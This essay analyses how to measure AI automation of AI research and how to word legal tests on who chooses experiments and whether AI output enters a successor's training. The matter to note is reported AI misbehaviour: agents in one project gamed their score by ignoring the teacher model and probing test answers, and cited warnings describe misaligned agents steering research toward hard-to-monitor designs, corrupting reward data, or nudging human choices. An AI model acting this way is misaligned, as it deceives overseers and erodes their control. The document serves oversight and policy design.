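Another scale, proposed for robots in *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026), may help with the wording. Its levels, from L0 to L5, depend partly on what a system changes. Some changes affect the components that a robot uses to do its tasks. Others affect the mechanism that improves the robot, such as the training configuration or the criterion for selecting between versions, and persist into later rounds of improvement. The Sanders-Casar bill's criterion of modifying one's own functions, as Roll Call reported it, doesn't make this distinction.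 If it did, the bill could exempt a coding agent that edits one of its own tools and still cover an agent that rewrites the procedure for training its successor.

### Rating the four kinds of AI help

The most useful idea from human-factors research is to rate each function separately, and Epoch AI's scale supplies numbers for those ratings. The table below uses both to rate the four kinds of AI help that laboratories have used since about 2021. The ratings are rough judgments of typical use in a single line of research. The action to select is the next experiment.

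| Kind of AI help | Acquiring information | Analysing it | Selecting the next experiment | Carrying it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code autocompletion | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Chat-assisted coding | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Coding agent | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Agent that runs a whole experiment | 4 | 4 | 2 to 5 | 4 |

The coding agent rates higher than the chatbot for acquiring information because it doesn't depend on what a programmer pastes in. An agent that runs whole experiments gets a 4 rather than a 5 for carrying them out, because people still had to intervene in more than half of the longer tasks that OpenAI's systems completed.

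The rating for selecting experiments is low for the first three kinds of help, but for an agent it can fall almost anywhere on the scale. If a researcher assigns the agent one experiment at a time, the agent at most suggests what to try next, which is a 2. If the researcher assigns a question and leaves the rest to the agent, as in Anthropic's April project on supervising stronger models, the rating is 5. The software could be identical in both cases, so an inspector applying the experiment-choice test has to look at what people asked the tools to do, not just which tools a laboratory uses. Averaging the agent's four ratings would obscure the difference, because the average is 3.5 if a person picks each experiment and only 4.25 if no person picks any, even though the test depends entirely on who picks them.

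### Loop closure on a scale of its own

None of these ratings shows whether the work goes into another model. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the point that more AI participation isn't in itself evidence of sustained self-improvement, and that a claim of autonomous self-improvement has to specify both how much people are involved and where. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, keep these questions apart in a survey of 1,250 papers. They classify each system by what it improves, which can be its behaviour in use, its behaviour through further training, the evaluator that judges it, or the research process. Separately, they classify it by loop closure, which for them depends on who validates the improvement:

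- With a human in the loop, a person reviews each change.
- With a human on the loop, an automatic signal, such as a software test or another model's score, judges the changes, while people audit the outcome and control deployment.
- In a closed loop, the system generates, validates and applies its own improvements without human review.

Ratings on the ZGCM rubric confirm that autonomy and loop closure don't always go together. The nightly job that retrains a model on its own mathematics answers is a closed loop but only L2, because people specified the whole procedure. Anthropic's April project was roughly L4, though its loop was open.

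A system can also rate highly on both. Chen and colleagues describe A-Evolve-Training, which ran the whole post-training of a 30-billion-weight model over several weeks with no human in the loop. In each of four rounds, it proposed changes to the data and the training recipe, launched the runs, read the evaluations and decided what to keep. It scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard, against 0.87 for the best human entry, and came eighth out of roughly 4,000. Partway through, it detected that its internal score was rising without a gain on the external measure, and changed its search to treat further rises as a bad sign. People had set the objective and limited what it could try, so it would be L4 on the ZGCM rubric. The experiment-choice test would prohibit it, but a ban starting at L5 would not.

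Nearly all the systems in the survey have a human on the loop, meaning that an automatic signal selects the data and people look at the results afterwards. The training-input test as worded therefore prohibits much more than closed loops. The survey includes 340 papers on systems that generate data, rewards or other signals for their own training, and a literal rule would presumably prohibit the methods in most of them. To prohibit only closed loops, a drafter would have to accept a person's approval of the finished weights in place of a person's selection of the data. That rule would be weaker but much easier to comply with.

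Loop closure can't replace the autonomy ratings, however. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their axes take the objective as given, so the axes show who checks an improvement against the current measure but not whether that measure is still the right one. A person who approves every change to a model because its test score went up counts as being in the loop, even if the test no longer measures anything useful.

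## Measuring the autonomy level inside a laboratory

To rate a whole laboratory on Epoch AI's scale, someone has to list the tasks its people and agents do, find out how they carried out a sample of those tasks, rate each one, combine the ratings and publish the result. Anthropic did this in September 2026 for its R&D Automation Index. Every step involved choices that another company could reasonably have made differently, and some of those choices can change the laboratory's rating a great deal.

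### How Anthropic built its index

Anthropic rated a sample of its work because rating everything would be impossible. Around 30,000 agents were active at any one time on its busiest internal platform, according to PyTorchKR's *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how the company collected about 15,000 model-development tasks from the work records, Slack messages and other documents of July 2026. Anthropic sorted these into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the finest level, several times as many as in Epoch AI's catalogue. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation levels.

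For August 2026, the index put 26% of the work at level 4, where AI leads and a human supervises, up from below 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 ("collaborates") or higher, and none of the work Anthropic measured was at level 5, fully autonomous.

A ban starting at level 5 would therefore have stopped none of the measured work, and one starting at level 4 would have stopped about a quarter of it. A drafter using the February figure, from six months earlier, would have expected a level 4 ban to stop almost nothing, so a ban's effect could change this much before the law passed.

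The sample probably captures agents' work better than people's, because agents log nearly everything they do, whereas two researchers who settle on the next experiment over lunch may leave no record. If so, the index would undercount the human choices that matter most for the experiment-choice test. The comparison with February has a similar weakness if Anthropic used the July list for both months, because that list would leave out anything people did in February but had stopped doing by July.

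A more obvious worry about the ratings is that one Claude model was judging the work of others. The judge might overrate autonomy by giving Claude credit for work that a person had steered closely, or underrate it by seeing an approval in the log and missing that the person had stopped checking the work. Using a separate model helps less than using a separate person, because two versions of Claude may well make the same mistake. PyTorchKR notes that outside verification would require a method shared between companies, and a check of the judge by a third party or another company's model. It would also be fairly cheap to have people rate a few hundred of the tasks without seeing the judge's answers, and publish how often they agreed with the judge.

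Small disagreements about ratings could change the headline figure of 26% a lot. At least 64% of the work was rated level 3, just below the level counted in that figure. If a more lenient judge moved a quarter of that work up to level 4, the figure would rise to at least 42%. But the rise since February is too large for lenient judging to explain easily, unless the judge applied different standards to the two months.

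### Turning ratings into a percentage

A statement that AI leads 26% of the work also depends on the unit of work. Imagine a laboratory with 100 tasks, of which AI leads 26. Each AI-led task takes one hour of a person's time a week and 50 hours of an agent's. Each of the other 74 takes ten hours of a person's time and five of an agent's. The laboratory could then report any of these figures:

| How the laboratory weights its tasks | Share of work that AI leads |
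|---|---|
| By hours of human time | 3% |
| Every task equally | 26% |
| By hours of agent time | 78% |

All three figures are correct. Weighting tasks by human hours would be a bad choice for a regulator, because a task would count for less as AI took over more of it. Equal weights avoid this, but choosing the next experiment then counts no more than tidying up a chart. Weighting by importance would be better in principle, but it would give the company another judgment it could make in its own favour. Two laboratories' figures can be compared only if both use the same method.

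Even perfect weights would not solve the problem with averages that Pistillo and colleagues raise. Suppose two laboratories each have ten lines of research, each with ten equally weighted tasks. One line is designing reward signals for training the next model.

| Tasks that AI leads | Laboratory A | Laboratory B |
|---|---|---|
| Reward design | 2 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| The other nine lines together | 24 of 90 | 16 of 90 |
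| Whole laboratory | 26 of 100 | 26 of 100 |

Laboratories A and B would both publish 26%. In laboratory A, people still do or closely direct most of the work in every line of research. In laboratory B, AI leads all the work on reward design, including choosing the experiments, and the next model will learn from the results. Most of the dangers described in the earlier discussion of a ban's purpose would be present in B but not in A.

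Apollo Research proposes publishing automation levels for each category of task, using one standard list, and adding a flag for any line of research in which AI leads every task. Laboratory B would have to raise a flag, but laboratory A would not. The flag takes little extra work once the tasks are rated, but the rater must keep track of which project each task came from. Anthropic's categories, as IT之家 describes them, group tasks by kind. If the judge gave one rating to each category, that rating could hide a single project that ran with no human involvement among others where people were usually involved, which would weaken the finding that nothing was at level 5.

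The flag is also easy to avoid. Laboratory B could have a person write the weekly summary for the reward-design project, which would leave AI leading nine tasks out of ten and remove the flag. It could also merge the project with one that people run. A better trigger for the experiment-choice test would be AI leading the tasks that involve deciding what to try next, regardless of who writes the summaries.

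A laboratory could manipulate the headline figure in similar ways. If it splits 20 of its human-led tasks into three smaller ones each, its total rises from 100 tasks to 140, and the share that AI leads falls from 26% to 19% with no change in what anyone does. A company that wanted to impress investors could split the AI-led tasks instead. A laboratory could also change its descriptions, since "supervised the agent" suggests level 4 and "directed the agent closely" suggests level 3. Anthropic expects its numbers to shift if companies coordinate to slow down frontier development. Such a shift might reflect a real change in how Anthropic works, but once a number has legal consequences, outsiders will need a way to distinguish real changes from relabelling. It would help if an outside body wrote the task list and finalized it before the measurement period began.

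### OpenAI's agent workdays and success rates

OpenAI compares the total time its agents run with the total time its staff work, counting eight hours as a workday. Until June 2026, the agents' total was smaller. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday, and Pistillo and colleagues give a figure of 5.7 for November. The November figure is equivalent to roughly two agents running day and night for each person at work.

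Calculating this ratio doesn't require anyone to judge how autonomous a task was, so it is harder to dispute than Anthropic's index. But it measures effort, so an agent that spends all night on a hopeless idea adds as much to the ratio as one that spends the night making a discovery, and a faster model that does the same job in half the time lowers it. The ratio also depends on how running time is defined. Pistillo and colleagues cite Anthropic's statement that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time idle, waiting for human input. A company that counted whole sessions would therefore report about five times as much agent time as one that counted only active work.

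The ratio is another average, and researchers use agents very unevenly. In mid-August the median researcher at OpenAI used more than $600 of agent computing a day at the company's public prices, while a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. Udinmwen reports that by November some were using up to $23,000 a day. A few heavily automated projects could account for much of the 5.7 ratio.

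OpenAI also measures how often agents succeed at the tasks researchers give them. In its September study, an AI classifier judged the outcome of each task, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably need. Success rates generally rose between January and July. In the November results that Udinmwen describes, agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but far less often on complex inference code, a difference that a single success rate for the whole laboratory would not have shown.

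Success without help is a better measure for a rule about autonomy than running time. A log can record whether a person stepped in, but it is harder to tell from the log whether that person changed the direction of the research or just supplied a missing password. The September study also left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. That makes sense for getting an accurate success rate, but it is much easier to establish whether a program runs than whether an experiment was worth doing, so the rates describe execution better than direction-setting.

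OpenAI's breakdown of what its agents write has a similar limitation. High-level planning accounts for very little of it, but this is weak evidence that people still choose the experiments, because an agent may choose an experiment in one sentence and then write thousands of lines of code to build it.

### Why the share of code has stopped being useful

Journalists most readily quote the share of code that AI writes, but even that figure depends on definitions. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* and an article in The Decoder covered the same Anthropic essay on the company's automation, but The Decoder put the share at more than 90%. The two figures may cover different things, such as code merged into the company's main codebase and all the code anyone produced. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic as saying that Claude wrote more than 90% of merged code in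 November 2026.

Once the share of code written by AI has passed 90%, it can hardly rise any further, whatever happens to autonomy. AI writes all of the code both when a researcher tells an agent exactly which change to make and when the agent picks ten experiments by itself and programs them. These two cases would get opposite results on the experiment-choice test. OpenAI says its own code figures are easy to collect but have an uncertain relationship to research progress.

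Pistillo and colleagues expect ratios of AI work to human work to lose their meaning too. Their example is OpenAI's machine-verified resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The company ran around 10,000 agents on it for 88 hours. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that one person reading full-time would need 3,500 to 4,500 years to read the text the agents produced. If all the agents ran throughout, the project used about 110,000 agent workdays. In a laboratory of 1,000 people, it would raise one month's ratio of agent workdays to human workdays by 5.5, even if ordinary research had not changed.

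### Measures of what people still do

Since AI's share of the activity will soon be close to its maximum on most measures, it may be more informative to measure the human role. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes several metrics of this kind. A company could record how researchers divide their time, how it uses AI in high-stakes decisions, and which permissions its AI systems have. The paper describes these as feasible starting points for tracking human oversight. It also suggests assessing how well past oversight worked, for example by finding AI errors that human reviewers missed, but says this would probably take the most effort.

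Measuring researchers' time would already be useful. The Decoder reports that human code review has become the new bottleneck at Anthropic. If review hours fell while the amount of code kept growing, and AI's share of that code stayed above 90% throughout, reviewers would either have better tools or be reading less of the code.

For the experiment-choice test, the most relevant item is probably the use of AI in high-stakes decisions, provided the company counts choosing major experiments as one of them. Permissions are easier to inspect because they are settings in a computer system, but an agent with permission to launch experiments may still launch only those a person picked. As a measure between these two, Pistillo and colleagues propose reporting how much computing power agents may spend on experiments at their own discretion. If that amount is zero, people might still approve whatever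 an agent suggests, but agents couldn't run experiments that nobody had authorized without breaking the laboratory's rules.

Other metrics in the paper are more indirect. One is the capital share of research spending, the part that goes to inputs such as chips instead of salaries. It should rise as AI replaces researchers, but it would also rise if chips became more expensive. Chan and colleagues accept that no single metric tracks automation perfectly and recommend using several together. For example, they think an increase in AI's role in high-stakes decisions might be harmless by itself but could raise significant concerns if defects in AI-generated research were also increasing.

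### What companies would have to report

Companies currently publish these figures voluntarily. OpenAI says that it and other developers should be required to publicly track their progress toward recursive self-improvement, so the industry isn't uniformly opposed to mandatory reporting. It is harder to decide which figures to require and who gets to see them.

The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act's estimates of work completed without human review would measure something that Anthropic's index doesn't. A company with 26% of its work at level 4 and none at level 5 could report that AI completes nothing without review, because a human supervises and approves level 4 work. If "review" means that a person has examined what the agent did, the same company could report that AI completes almost everything without review. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that less than 0.01% of agent activity reaches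 a dedicated human safety reviewer, although other employees may check the quality of much more.

California already requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, and New York has similar requirements. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that companies could add information about automation to these documents. This would be quicker than creating a new reporting system, but model reports cover individual models at public release, while the degree of automation concerns the whole laboratory. Anthropic's automation figure rose from below 1% to 26% between February and August 2026. Quarterly reports would track changes that fast better than reports tied to product launches.

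At the federal level, Pistillo and colleagues want a government standards body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, to set up a task force to write a common reporting standard. Companies could then make some disclosures to the government in confidence. Chan and colleagues also favour confidential reporting, possibly combined into totals for the whole industry. Industry totals would protect trade secrets but worsen the averaging problem, since one fully AI-led project would be even harder to notice among the work of several companies than within one. The government would need each company's figures, broken down by line of research, even if it published only the total.

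Confidentiality has already limited what the public can learn from an outside assessment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive access to the company to judge how much AI was speeding up its research. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and it redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That concern is fair, especially to anyone worried about the speed of AI progress, but it leaves readers largely trusting METR's reading of evidence that, as METR acknowledges, often had several plausible interpretations. Pistillo and colleagues add that a planned check of how much computing power went to safety was dropped partway through.

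Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several organizations, give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams, and have them monitor figures such as the automation index. They could test the 26% directly by drawing their own sample of tasks and rating it without using Claude. Their access would depend on Anthropic's consent, whereas a law could give a government evaluator the same access without it. The law could also require the company to publish the overall result and any flagged lines of research while keeping the technical details confidential.

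## Testing whether humans still choose the experiments

An autonomy rating records how much of the work AI does, but an inspector applying the experiment-choice test has to establish specifically who decided what the laboratory would try. "Choosing an experiment" is too loose a description, because every experiment results from several decisions, and people may make some of them and agents the rest.

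### Five decisions and the records they leave

Suppose a laboratory wants its next model to make fewer mistakes when it reads long documents. Someone has to pick that problem. Someone guesses at a cause, perhaps that the training data contains too few long texts, and someone designs an experiment to check the guess. Then someone decides what the result means and whether the idea deserves a hundred times more computing power. An inspector could ask for a different record of each decision:

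| Decision | In the example | Record that would show who made it |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Work on long documents | The agents' first instructions, and any earlier AI-written plan that suggested the problem |
| Hypothesis | The training data has too few long texts | Dated notes and agent transcripts that show where the idea first appeared |
| Experiment | Train two small models, one of them on three times as many long texts | The experiment's specification with its editing history, and the log of who launched the job |
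| Reading of the result | The gain is real, and the long texts caused it | The AI's analysis beside the final write-up, and the log of who opened the raw results |
| Scaling up | Use the new data in a much larger run | The approval form, with the options on it and the name of whoever drafted them |

The date an idea first appears is better evidence of who came up with it than the name on a document. If an agent suggests a hypothesis on Monday and a researcher types it into the project plan on Tuesday, the plan will carry the researcher's name, and only Monday's transcript will show where the hypothesis came from. An agent that can edit files might delete that transcript, even by accident, so the laboratory should keep copies where agents can't reach them.

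Chan and colleagues suggest studying the decision to scale up by adding a short survey to the existing approval process for large training runs. Respondents would say, for example, whether AI generated the options and whether people adopted its recommendation without significant changes. They warn that researchers may understate AI's part to protect their reputations. Under a prohibition, researchers would also have a legal reason to understate it, so an inspector should check the answers against the transcripts.

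Interpreting a result is the hardest decision to document, because a person can open a file without taking anything in. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* proposes that independent auditors question the people responsible for an experiment, much as examiners question a doctoral student, without letting them use AI. Together, those people would need to understand the design thoroughly and know the findings well, but they wouldn't have to explain the root causes of a model's behaviour. A team that can't say why it ran this experiment and not another probably didn't meaningfully choose it. But the inspector also needs the transcripts, because a team could give a good explanation by studying an AI's plan before the audit.

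### What people and agents decided in the April project

Anthropic's April 2026 project on weak models supervising stronger ones shows how the five decisions can be split between humans and AI agents. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used small open models as the teacher (about 0.5 billion weights) and the student (about 4 billion). Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and closed 23% of the performance gap between the teacher and a student trained on correct answers. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then closed 97% of it in five days.

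Besides the problem and the scoring, people chose the models and the data. They also influenced the hypotheses by giving each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as reweighting the data. The agents turned these into specific ideas, designed and ran the experiments, and interpreted the results. People then checked the results and disqualified some because agents had cheated. One agent noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, and ignored the teacher altogether. Others worked out individual test answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. The researchers had predicted none of these tricks. People also decided to try one of the better methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a production model, where it gained half a point, which could easily be noise.

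The project therefore fails the experiment-choice test on the third decision and passes on the first and last. The second and fourth are mixed, but the human part in both mattered. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that agents with assigned starting points recovered more than four times as much of the gap as the two researchers had. Agents without assigned starting points soon settled on similar ideas and recovered almost three times as much as the researchers. A few words from a person seem to have made a large difference, so an inspector shouldn't judge the human contribution by its length.

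The difference between 23% and 97% exaggerates how much better the agents were at research. If the two researchers worked eight-hour days, they put in about 112 hours, compared with the agents' 800. The agents could also submit predictions as often as they liked, which let them tune their methods to the test. On problems they hadn't used for tuning, their best method still recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding, but the second-best recovered 75% in mathematics and made coding performance worse. Despite these limitations, laboratories already have a strong economic reason to let agents choose the experiments when a problem has a clear score, because the agents cost only about $22 an hour.

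### Choosing a next step after a wrong turn

In a separate study, Anthropic tested whether a model could pick a better next step than a researcher had. It took real sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers were using Claude to investigate open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. It found 129 moments when the researcher had taken an unhelpful direction before getting back on track. Each model saw only the work up to that moment and proposed what to do next. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the proposal was better than the researcher's actual step. It preferred the proposals of Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, 51% of the time, and those of Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, 64% of the time.

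The comparison does not show that Mythos Preview chose better than Anthropic's researchers, because Anthropic had picked moments when the researchers chose badly. If two equally good researchers each make a bad choice one time in five, independently of each other, the second will have chosen well in 80% of the moments when the first chose badly, and will look far better if only those moments are counted. In real research, everyone often chooses badly at the same hard moments, so the effect would be smaller, but a model only as good as the researchers could still make the better choice well over half the time.

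Anthropic also ran the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move had been strong, and the models won only about 20% of those comparisons. If every moment in research were either a wrong turn or a strong move, and the best model won 64% of comparisons on wrong turns and 20% on strong moves, it would win half of all comparisons only if about 68% of researchers' choices were wrong turns. That is hard to believe. The 20% figure is also some evidence that the judge didn't just favour Claude's suggestions. But the judge knew where the researcher's step had led, and the model's suggestions were never tried.

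The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative than either figure alone, because the selection of moments affected both models' figures. With 129 moments, each figure has a margin of error of eight or nine points, so the rise is probably real but its size is uncertain.

A later experiment, *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), avoided the selection problem. It gave people and models the same eight AI research problems. Each participant described experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent carried them out for everyone, so programming skill made no difference. The human baseline was the best attempt at each problem by any of the 24 experts, and it took 2.3 times as much computing time as Claude Opus 5.5 needed to reach the same scores (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). But Jaffe and Sherburn had fixed the problems in advance and made them easy to check, with quick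 feedback. The result therefore applies to choosing and interpreting experiments, and possibly to forming hypotheses, but not to choosing problems. On problems of this kind, the best model now chooses experiments better than people do, but the experiment-choice test still leaves that choice to people.

### Choosing from a menu

Many laboratories will probably try to comply by having an AI propose eight experiments and a researcher pick one. In information theory, one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Picking one of eight equally likely options takes three such answers, so the researcher supplies at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If about a million experiments were worth considering, choosing one from scratch would take about 20 bits, and the AI would have supplied the other 17 by narrowing the choice to eight.

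Three bits is the maximum, and the researcher reaches it only by picking each option equally often. Suppose instead that the AI ranks its proposals and the researcher takes the top one 90% of the time, spreading the other picks evenly over the remaining seven. Each of those seven then has a probability of 0.1/7, or 1 in 70, and the average information in a pick is

0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) + 0.1 × log₂ 70 ≈ 0.14 + 0.61 = 0.75 bits.

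That is less than the result of a coin toss. An inspector could estimate the figure for any project from a few hundred picks if the laboratory keeps every menu with its ranking.

The figure measures how unpredictable the picks are, which isn't the same as judgment. Someone who picked by rolling an eight-sided die would supply the full three bits. A researcher who studied every menu and agreed with a very good ranking would supply 0.75 bits, and so would one who clicked on the top item without reading. Telling those two apart requires testing the reviewers themselves. In a trial that Pistillo and colleagues cite, people 86% of the time chose the option that their AI agent had secretly been told to favour. A low figure is best used as a reason to look at a project more closely.

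It also matters who proposed the options. Chen and colleagues divide direction-setting into judging the proposed directions and deciding which directions to propose. Researchers can now test models on the first. In a benchmark called SoundnessBench, twelve frontier models assessed 1,099 research proposals and were too optimistic about them. Chen and colleagues know of no measure for the second, which includes noticing that a question is no longer worth asking. A person who picks from an AI's list does only the judging. A drafter could count the pick as a human choice only if the researcher was free to reject all eight proposals and write a ninth. The inspector would then check how often researchers did so.

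### Batches and standing goals

People can also approve many experiments at once. A researcher who asks for the same training run at 200 different learning rates (the learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights) has chosen one experiment with 200 parts. But if an agent writes 200 unrelated proposals and the researcher approves the whole list, the agent has chosen nearly everything. The job log would show 200 runs and one approval in both cases. Under a workable rule, an approval would cover only runs whose purpose and design the approver saw, and it would lapse when the agent changed the plan.

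Laboratories have a reason to avoid batches like the second one. Wen and colleagues also tried having Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance, and the agents did much worse. Many of the ideas sounded sensible but failed, and committing to them used computing power that the agents would otherwise have redirected after the first bad results.

A standing goal avoids this drawback. The researcher tells the agents to raise a particular score and then lets them work on their own, as in Anthropic's code-speed test. The researcher chooses only the problem and the measure of success, no matter how many experiments follow, so a literal test of whether humans choose the experiments would prohibit this arrangement. It would also prohibit a great deal of harmless work, because an agent that tries a second setting after the first one crashes has arguably chosen an experiment.

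### Computing power that agents may spend at their own discretion

A rule could limit how much computing power agents may use on experiments between human decisions, which would avoid having to decide which of an agent's choices are big enough to count. Pistillo and colleagues propose this quantity for transparency reports, but it could also serve as a legal limit. It is relatively easy to inspect because the software that assigns jobs to chips can log each job's size and the account that submitted it. A low limit would let agents debug their code and try out ideas on a small scale, but require them to return to a person before doing anything large.

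*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) lists compute limits on experiments among the tools for catching agents that misuse a laboratory's chips, for instance by starting unauthorized training runs. A limit has to be much tighter to keep people choosing the experiments than to catch gross misuse. In TasteVal, each attempt at a problem could use up to 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. That allowance would let an agent finish a whole small project, at a level above the best human expert, without consulting anyone. Yet it comes to roughly 10<sup>20</sup> operations, about 1% of the amount at which MIRI's draft treaty would start to monitor a training run.

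The allowance has to apply to a whole group of agents that can coordinate, since a thousand agents with 40 hours each would have 40,000 hours between them. It should also cover the computing that agents use to reason, which TasteVal didn't count, because an agent short of chip time for experiments might compensate by reasoning longer about each one. Clymer and colleagues likewise want developers to notice when agents use unusually large amounts of computing for reasoning.

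A fixed allowance would also permit more progress as models improve. Jaffe and Sherburn found that the frontier models' advantage in computing time had doubled about every three months since December 2025. If that continued for a year, agents could do in one hour of chip time what had taken about 16, and a regulator would have to keep cutting the allowance to hold them to the same amount of progress. But the trend comes from only eight problems, and the models' final scores rose much more slowly, doubling about every 15 months.

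People could get around the limit by renewing the allowance whenever it ran out. An inspector should check how many renewals each person grants as well as their size, because someone who grants 300 a day can't have thought much about any of them. The amount of computing an experiment uses is also a poor guide to its importance. A small experiment on reward signals might influence the next model more than one on chip efficiency that uses far more computing.

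### How good a test it is

The best argument for the experiment-choice test is that whoever chooses the experiments can steer a laboratory without doing anything that looks wrong. Pistillo and colleagues give the examples of a misaligned agent (one whose goals differ from its developers') favouring model designs that people will find hard to monitor, or approving safety experiments that waste resources. Each experiment might be competently designed and honestly reported, so someone reviewing the code or the results would find no fault. A person with their own research plan is more likely to notice that the work has drifted from it. This is a good reason to keep people in charge of problems and hypotheses, but a weaker reason to have them choose every run.

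The most serious objection is that a laboratory could pass the test while AI still improves AI at almost full strength. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models a feedback loop in which better AI makes research more productive, which in turn produces better AI. In the model, operational closure is the fraction of the possible gain that survives the whole development process. This fraction can be high even when people play a substantial part, as long as the laboratory evaluates and adopts AI contributions efficiently. A researcher who quickly picks good proposals from an AI's list would hardly reduce it. The test might therefore permit a fast and powerful loop in which a person chooses from the list, while prohibiting an agent that chooses its own experiments on a toy problem.

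How much human choice slows research in practice is a separate, empirical question. The objection matters less to a drafter who wants people to understand and control the research than to one who mainly fears speed. A drafter who wants understanding and control could require people to choose the problem and approve each hypothesis, and could limit the computing power that agents may use before they report back. Under that rule, the agents in the April project could still have designed every experiment, but they would have had to bring each new idea to a person before using much computing power on it.

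## Testing whether AI outputs enter a successor's training without human selection

Even if people approve every hypothesis, a laboratory could train a successor on a billion AI-written exercises that nobody has opened. The training-input test would prohibit this because it requires a person to select any AI output that enters a successor's training. To apply the test, an inspector has to know how AI output can reach the successor and how closely a person must look at the output for it to count as selected.

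### How AI output reaches the next model

The most familiar way for AI outputs to enter a successor's training is as generated text. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists synthetic data from other models among the training sources, and Anthropic says the same of Claude Sonnet 5.5. According to Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, some of that model's synthetic data came from Anthropic models that weren't on the market. The company may also train on conversations that users have agreed to share and on data from employees' use of internal models. Such conversations include the models' answers, so AI text can enter training even when it wasn't generated for that purpose. Web pages can also contain AI text. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a Chinese developer's report on its own model, describes filtering out text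 by less capable models because it mostly restates existing information.

AI also builds practice environments for reinforcement learning. *IQuest-Q1* (2026) describes a model for command-line agents. Its developers had their own model drive the construction of programming environments, while a loop of AI judges repaired defective ones. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) describes a loop in which validated tasks go into reinforcement learning and failures update the components that generate the next set of tasks.

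Labels and preference judgments indicate which answers are good. In *Autodata* (2026), Kulikov, Whitehouse and colleagues at Meta had an AI write exam questions, reference answers and marking schemes. People still make some preference judgments, including crowd workers hired by Anthropic, but Chen and colleagues describe self-rewarding models, which judge their own answers. AI also supplies reward signals in ordinary safety training. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explains in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that an AI usually checks whether a model's actions fit a written specification or "constitution", and the training rewards the model accordingly.

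An AI filter can shape a model's training data without adding any AI-written text. DeepSeek used a small model, SmolVLM, to score documents that mix text and images, and kept the high-quality ones. People may have made all the remaining documents, but SmolVLM's scores determined which ones the new model was trained on. A rule about AI outputs that "enter" training might not cover this, so a drafter should write "enter or determine".

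Finally, AI can write the training code or choose the settings and the architecture. Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, and A-Evolve-Training, the automated post-training system described earlier, changed its own training recipe. This route fits the test badly, because one line of code can affect every item in the training data. The test should probably count only code and settings that determine what the model learns, such as the program that computes rewards, and require a person to read each change to them.

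A test that covered only generated text would be simpler but would leave large gaps. Pistillo and colleagues warn that a misaligned model could pass its flaws on to a successor by corrupting reward models, classifiers or preference data, as well as training text.

### Four depths of human selection

"Selection" could mean anything from reading every item to approving a plan. The table assumes a batch of a billion items, a reading time of one minute per item, and a working year of 2,000 hours.

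| Depth | What a person does | Human time |
|---|---|---|
| Each item | Reads every item and accepts or rejects it | About 8,300 working years |
| A sample | Reads 3,000 random items and accepts or rejects the batch | 50 hours |
| The filter | Writes or approves the automatic rule that admits items | Perhaps a few days |
| The recipe | Approves the plan to generate material, filter it and train on it | Perhaps one meeting |

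The first figure is a billion minutes divided by 60 minutes an hour and 2,000 working hours a year. A thousand full-time readers would need more than eight years, by which time the model would be obsolete. A billion items is a reasonable assumption. DeepSeek trained its model on 45 trillion tokens (the fragments into which a model divides its input). If AI had written just 1% of them, a person reading 240 words a minute would need about 12,000 working years to read that portion, assuming three quarters of a word per token.

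Item review is practical for small sets, however. Kulikov and colleagues ended up with 1,300 computer science exam questions, which a reviewer spending ten minutes on each would finish in under six weeks. Reviewing the thousand environments that one company employee described at the Georgetown workshop, at an hour each, would take half a working year. Laboratories can reuse an environment many times, so careful review of each one is worth the time.

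But reviewing the environments doesn't cover everything the model learns from, because it also learns from its attempts, and it may make thousands in each environment. Some training material isn't even readable. Chen and colleagues describe on-policy self-distillation, in which one model acts as both teacher and student. The teacher copy gets extra information, such as a correct solution, and the student copy learns to match the probabilities that the teacher assigns to each possible next token. A person couldn't tell from reading those probabilities whether to accept them.

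Reviewing a random sample takes much less work than reviewing every item. If a fraction *p* of the items is defective, the chance of finding no defects in *n* random items is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this equal to 5% with *n* = 3,000 gives *p* ≈ 0.1%. A reviewer who finds no defects in 3,000 random items can therefore say with 95% confidence that at most about one item in a thousand is defective. For other sample sizes, the bound is roughly 3/*n*.

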